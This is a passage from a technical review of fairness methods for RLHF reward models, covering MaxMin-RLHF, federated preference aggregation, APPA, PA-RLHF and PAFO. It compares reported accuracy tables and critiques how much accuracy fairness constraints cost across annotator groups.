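Choi and colleagues also plotted accuracy on BBQ's ambiguous questions against unfairness for Gemma. They varied β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, from 0.02 to 0.5. They describe the trade-off as particularly robust for β between 0.03 and 0.1, with fairness gains at comparable accuracy. In an earlier draft, they noted a surprising sensitivity to β, for example at 0.05.

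The curve varies β, which only controls how strongly the policy follows an already constrained reward model, so it doesn't show how much preference accuracy the reward model loses to the fairness constraint. Varying the tolerance would show this loss, because each point would be a reward model trained with a different limit on the gap, starting from one with no limit.

The vertical axis would also need to show accuracy on held-out preference pairs. BBQ questions have fixed correct answers, and a reward model could get better at choosing them while getting worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. *PEBS* (2026) provides a possible baseline. Its unconstrained 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on PRISM, correctly ranked 64.00% of 5,402 pairs from new participants. If a constrained version disagreed with it on a tenth of those pairs, the test could measure the difference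 in accuracy to within about ±0.8 percentage points. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger because the pairs come from only 278 people.

### Reward models that score fairness

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to rate how free of bias each step of a language model's reasoning is, rather than to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model learned from 255,000 steps labelled by GPT-4o-mini. The language model reasons through a decision several times, and conclusions from fairer reasoning get more weight in the final vote. In predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, this method narrowed the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. That accuracy concerns the predictions about defendants, so the result doesn't show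 how much a fairness constraint would reduce preference accuracy.

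## Experiments with groups of annotators who disagree

When groups of annotators want different things, giving priority to the worst-off group has lowered average scores by as much as 14% in published experiments, though in many other cases the average rose. Most of those gains seem to come from better training or from specifying whose preferences the model should predict, so they don't show that fairness itself leaves the average intact. Most of the annotators are also simulated, so their preferences are tidier than real people's.

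### How averaging favors the majority

A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, show that the pooled Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when

P(A preferred) = Σ (share of group u in the data) × P_u(A preferred)

Suppose 80% of the comparisons come from a majority that picks answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and the rest from a minority that picks A 20% of the time. On average, A is picked 76% of the time, which gives it a margin of 1.15 over B. The minority's choices reduce that margin, but A still scores higher, so best-of-N sampling would never pick B over A.

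Averaging favors groups that choose consistently as well as groups that are large, so the larger group's preference doesn't always win. If 60% of the comparisons come from people who pick A over B 55% of the time, and 40% come from people who pick A 5% of the time, A's average is 35% and B wins.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that suit a particular group. With two groups, the bound is nine times as high for a group that supplies 10% of the data as for one that supplies 90%. From this they derive what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward model. The trained policy must score lower on a group's own reward objective than the best policy for that group, and the lower bound on this gap depends on the group's share of the data in the same way. Neither bound determines how much preference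 accuracy a group loses.

Their experiment does measure accuracy. It used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and trained a single reward model on both groups in varying proportions. The last column averages the reward model's accuracy on the two groups, weighted by each group's share of the training users.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted average |
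|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by treating the groups equally. In a population with a 10:1 ratio, the model trained on balanced data would be 67.1% accurate on average, compared with 68.9% for the model trained on the unbalanced population. Balancing the data would therefore reduce average accuracy by 1.8 points (2.6% in relative terms) and raise minority accuracy by 28 points.

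That is a much better trade-off than in the earlier example of ten annotators, where every member of the majority lost a point for each point the minority gained. However, the majority's loss of 4.8 points may be partly chance. The percentages are consistent with only 250 test pairs per group, in which case the loss is 12 pairs.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts annotators into groups without using group labels. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats. In their tests with two groups, four rounds were enough to sort every annotator correctly. The method then trains one policy with reinforcement learning. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise that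 group's reward.

This step compares reward levels across separately trained reward models. Human comparisons don't determine those levels, so an arbitrary difference between them could make one group count as the worst off throughout training.

GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with those of the original 7-billion-parameter model. For the two groups in the table above, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60.0% of comparisons. A policy trained with a single reward model on balanced data won 56.0% and 52.0%, and one trained on 10:1 data won 55.1% and 45.1%. MaxMin-RLHF had the highest average win rate in each of three such pairs of groups, and no single-reward policy beat it by more than about one percentage point for the majority group.

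These tests used only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points. They also don't isolate any loss caused by the max-min rule, because MaxMin-RLHF used two reward models and the other policies used one. That would require comparing it with a policy trained on the average of the same two reward models.

### Four ways of combining the same rewards

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares rules for combining the same groups' rewards. In federated RLHF, each group keeps its preference data to itself. A central server sends the policy's answers to the groups, gets only rewards back, and combines these into one reward for training.

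The policy, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, answered multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, with each country as one group. It estimated the probability that people would choose each option in one task and ranked the options in the other. A small model trained on survey data predicted each country's preferences, and the policy earned a higher reward the closer its answers came to these predictions. The scores measure agreement with predicted survey opinions, not accuracy on preference pairs.

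The server used the average, the minimum or the maximum of the groups' rewards, or an adaptive rule that gives lagging groups more weight. If h_g is group g's average reward so far, its weight is

w_g = exp(−h_g / 0.1) / Σ exp(−h / 0.1)

A group whose past reward is 0.1 lower than another's gets 2.7 times the weight. Srewa and colleagues call these weights alpha, but they are not the α of alpha-fair welfare. The weighted rewards then go into an exponential formula similar to Park and colleagues'. With many groups, the result is close to a weighted sum.

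Their fairness index is Jain's index for the groups' rewards on each question, averaged over questions. The adaptive rule switches to the plain average whenever this index reaches 0.9.

The ranking results below use the Borda score, which gives credit for each option in the right position and more credit for the top positions.

| Rule | Average score | Worst group's score | Fairness index |
|---|---|---|---|
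| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Compared with averaging, the minimum rule lowered the average score by 9% and also lowered the worst-off group's score. The adaptive rule raised the average by 0.03 and lowered the worst-off group's score by 0.02, the opposite of what it was designed to do. The paper's text gives 0.61 as the adaptive rule's score for the worst-off group, but its table lists 0.61 as the average.

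The minimum rule can hurt everyone partly because it applies to each question separately. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0.4 on one question, and 0.4 and 1 on another. A second policy gives both groups 0.5 on both questions. The minimum rule ranks the second policy higher because its lowest reward on each question is 0.5 instead of 0.4. But each group averages 0.7 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second. MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by comparing the groups' expected rewards over all prompts.

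Much of the variation in the table may also be due to chance. The maximum rule follows the best-served group, so it has no obvious way of helping the worst-off one. Yet when Srewa and colleagues trained with two other ranking rewards, it had the highest Borda average and the highest or joint-highest score for the worst-off group.

On the probability task, two of the three reward measures gave a fairness index of at least 0.97 before reinforcement learning began. The adaptive rule would then have been the same as plain averaging from the start, and the two rules did score almost identically.

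### Adaptive weights in APPA

In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) fixed this by raising the threshold to 0.99. They also smoothed each group's history so that one unusual batch affects the weights less. They tested the new rule on three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters and added a second survey, with US demographic groups. The table gives Borda scores for the ranking task, with the average first and the worst-off group second.

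| Survey | Model | Average rule | Minimum rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Global | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Global | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US | Llama | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
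| US | Qwen | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

The minimum rule reduced the average score most with Llama. On the global survey, it lowered the average by 14% and raised the worst group's score by only 3%. On the US survey, it lowered the average by 9% and raised the worst group's score by 9%. APPA reduced the average only for Gemma on the US survey, by 3%, while raising the worst group's score by 2%. In the other five rows, it improved both scores.

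APPA also beat averaging on both scores in the probability task with Gemma and Llama, on both surveys. It did less well with Qwen, the smallest model, on the US survey, where its average was 0.780 and the minimum rule's was 0.823.

APPA so often achieved a higher average than the average rule, which is odd because the average rule trains the policy to maximize the average. With perfect training and enough data, no other rule could do better on this measure, so the policies trained with the average rule must have fallen short of the best average they could have reached. Reweighting the groups seems to have helped training here, but these results don't show how much fairness would lower the average of a policy that was already trained as well as possible.

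The fairness index can also rise while the gap in group scores stays about the same. For Gemma on the global probability task, the index was 0.970 under the average rule and 0.9995 under the minimum rule, but the worst-off group scored about 0.03 below the average under both. The index measures differences within each question, and these can cancel out over many questions.

Srewa and colleagues conclude that APPA offers better trade-offs than fixed rules, but the only fixed rules they tested were the average and the minimum. These correspond to k = 0 and the limit as k goes to minus infinity in Park and colleagues' exponential rule. APPA's weights are the ones this rule implies at k = −10 when applied to each group's past average instead of its reward for a single answer. A fixed rule with k = −10 would therefore be a natural comparison, and might do just as well.

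### Experiments in which every group gains

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement in both accuracy and fairness from its method, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), which sorts raters into clusters by the answers they prefer and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. The data are 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 prefer concise answers, 20 detailed and 20 technical.

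| Group | One reward model | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The single reward model was less accurate than a coin flip, which would have raised overall accuracy to about 50% and closed the gap between groups. Almost any working method could therefore have improved both. Gopinadh and colleagues call group 1 the majority, but all three groups have the same number of raters, so the model's low accuracy on the other two can't be because group 1 outnumbers them.

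The gaps are uncertain too. Gopinadh and colleagues held out a quarter of the raters for testing, which leaves roughly 80 comparisons per group. In samples of that size, the best and worst of three groups would differ by about nine points on average even if all three had the same true accuracy. The remaining gap of 9.6 points could therefore be entirely chance. The gain in overall accuracy is too large to be entirely chance, but it comes from replacing one reward model with three and choosing among them according to the rater's tastes.

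*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger baseline and larger tests. It studies personalized reward models, which take information about the user as well as the prompt and answer. These models can still predict rare preferences poorly, because most of the training data come from users with common ones.

PAFO (Pareto Fairness Optimization) first trains a model on all users' data, then trains copies of it further on minority users' data. These copies are teachers for a final model, which learns to match the margins of the teacher for each user's group and to fit the human choices. Once trained, the final model needs no group labels, but it still receives a user identifier and examples of answers that user liked.

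PAFO builds on the personalized model P-RLHF. Zhao and colleagues tested PAFO on simulated users from two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP. In both, 15% of the users are in the minority.

| Method | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 87.9% | 56.7% | 78.8% | 31.5% |
| P-RLHF | 89.3% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 69.7% |
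| P-RLHF, fairness penalty | 90.1% | 71.3% | 79.0% | 69.1% |
| P-RLHF, more weight on minority | 90.1% | 73.3% | 76.4% | 72.7% |
| PAFO | 91.1% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

Compared with P-RLHF, PAFO improved minority accuracy by almost five points on both datasets without reducing majority accuracy. On DSP, the majority's gain of 0.3 points is small enough to be due to chance, but the minority's gain is about 70 of 1,500 test pairs, which is hard to explain by the choice of test pairs alone.

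### Why these gains are compatible with the theorems

The price of fairness can't be negative, because the fair outcome comes from the same utility set as the outcome with the highest total utility. When a fairness method raises average accuracy, either the baseline was not the most accurate model available, or the fairness method can reach outcomes that the baseline couldn't.

DSP shows both effects. It has five types of user, each preferring a different style of answer. The two majority types make up 60% and 25% of users, and the three minority types make up 5% each. Each test pair contains one answer in the user's preferred style and one in a style chosen at random from the other four.

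A model that identifies every style perfectly but has no information about who the user is would be most accurate if it ranked the styles by popularity. It would then be right for 92.6% of the majority's pairs and 25% of the minority's. Switching the order of two styles raises one type of user's accuracy by exactly as much as it lowers another's. The accuracies of the five types therefore always average 50%, and max-min fairness gives every type 50%.

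| Model on DSP | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, user unknown, most accurate | 92.6% | 25% | 82.5% |
| Ideal, user unknown, max-min fair | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal, user's type known | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary reward model | 78.8% | 31.5% | 71.7% |
| P-RLHF | 78.4% | 69.7% | 77.1% |
| PAFO | 78.7% | 74.5% | 78.1% |

If the model has no information about the user, max-min fairness reduces total utility by 39%. If it is given the user's type, fairness causes no loss, because the model can respond to each user in the style they want. Identifying the user replaces the old utility set with one in which the users' interests no longer conflict.

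The ordinary reward model was well inside the old Pareto frontier. An ideal model that didn't know the user could have matched its accuracy for the minority while being about 87% accurate for the majority, instead of 78.8%. Better training could therefore have helped both groups.

P-RLHF and PAFO are far beyond that frontier. Without information about the user, a model that was 75% accurate for the minority could be at most 18% accurate for the majority. But both methods are still well short of the new frontier, where accuracy would be 100% for both groups. PAFO's advantage over P-RLHF comes from moving closer to it, with the help of group labels during training and several extra rounds.

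Along a frontier, by contrast, one group can gain accuracy only if another loses it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they trained P-RLHF further on the minority's data alone. On DSP, minority accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, but majority accuracy fell from 78.4% to 49.4%.

### Comparisons that come closer to the price

The two fairness versions of P-RLHF provide better evidence than PAFO of how much fairness regularization reduces accuracy, because they change only the training objective. Giving minority pairs up to 1.3 times the normal weight lowered overall accuracy on DSP from 77.1% to 75.8%, a relative loss of 1.6%, and raised minority accuracy by 3.1 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 0.4 points for each point gained in minority accuracy. Between this model and the one trained further on minority data alone, it fell by about 2.1 points for each additional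 point. This fits the theoretical expectation that further steps towards fairness reduce accuracy more than the first ones.

On Personal-LLM, the same reweighting improved accuracy for both groups, so P-RLHF probably hadn't reached the point where one group can gain only if the other loses. The fairness penalty, which evens out rewards across users, raised overall accuracy by 0.8 points on Personal-LLM and 0.4 on DSP. But minority accuracy rose by only one point on Personal-LLM and fell by half a point on DSP. For both methods, Zhao and colleagues chose the settings that best preserved majority accuracy while still improving fairness, so stronger settings might have been worse for accuracy.

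In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a setting where a developer can afford human labels for only a fifth of the comparisons and uses an AI model's predictions for the rest. An α-fair rule allocates the human labels among simulated users, based on how accurate each user's labels are so far. The researchers varied α while keeping the model and the number of human labels fixed.

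Raising α from 0 to 6 improved label quality for the worst-off tenth of users by only 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. When Ding and colleagues also doubled the weight of a chosen target group, label quality rose by about four points for that group and fell by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average. After DPO training on two of the datasets, results for four combinations of α and group weight differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure.

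The small effect of α is partly due to the utility scale. On one dataset, label quality started at 0.82 on average and 0.77 for the worst-off tenth, and the rule adds 0.5 to both. At α = 6, an improvement for someone in the worst-off tenth then counts only about 1.25 times as much as the same improvement for an average user. The users also compete for labels, which is a milder conflict than the one between annotators who share a reward model and disagree about how it should rank the answers.

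To isolate the price for a reward model, a developer would keep the network, inputs, data and amount of training the same and change only the strength of the fairness term. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) contains a suitable objective for DPO:

loss = (1 − c) × average group loss + c × worst group's loss

The developer trains for the average at c = 0 and only for the worst-off group at c = 1. The paper introduces this mixture because training for the worst case often makes the average worse. Repeating the training several times at each of five or six values of c would trace the frontier, and the loss at each value would be the drop from the highest average accuracy.

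If the models trained at c = 0 didn't have the highest average, the developer would know that training hadn't reached the frontier and could improve the training before measuring anything else. A new method such as PAFO would need its own series of runs, because its best average might also be higher without the priority for minorities.

The test should use held-out choices by real people, with accuracy and log-likelihood reported for each group and for the population as a whole.
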